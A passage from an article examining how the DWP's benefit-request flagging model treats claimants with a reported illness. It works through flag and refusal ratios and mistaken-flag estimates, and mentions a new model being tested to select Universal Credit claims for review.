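The department's reasoning is only partly convincing. The model flagged people with a reported illness more than a third as often as other claimants, but they had a request flagged and then refused only about a fifth as often (0.37 × 0.55 = 0.20). They therefore received 1.8 times as many flags per refusal.

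We can't tell from the ratios alone whether people with a reported illness were more likely to face a mistaken flag, because that also depends on how many of the flags in the group without one are correct. Suppose the model flags 20 of every 1,000 people without a reported illness, and therefore 7.4 of every 1,000 people with one. If half the flags in the first group are correct, 10 of every 1,000 people in that group and about 5 of every 1,000 in the second face a mistaken flag. If 90% are correct, the figures are 2 and about 4, so people with a reported illness are more likely to face one.

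A mistaken flag typically delayed payment by one day, which may matter to someone with no money for food. In a letter to MPs, DWP said that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, saving less than £5 million. It has promised to retrain the model because of the group comparisons for age and nationality, but not on behalf of people with an illness.

Critics who oppose the system can use these figures as evidence, and so can critics who only want it to make fewer mistakes. But the figures can't settle whether the department should score people who need money urgently, which is the kind of question Bennett and Keyes want researchers to ask.

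The department is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). For many of these claims, the department already holds an official assessment of how the claimant's health limits their ability to work. It could compare those claimants with others without asking anyone for new information, although the comparison would miss disabled people who have never needed such an assessment.
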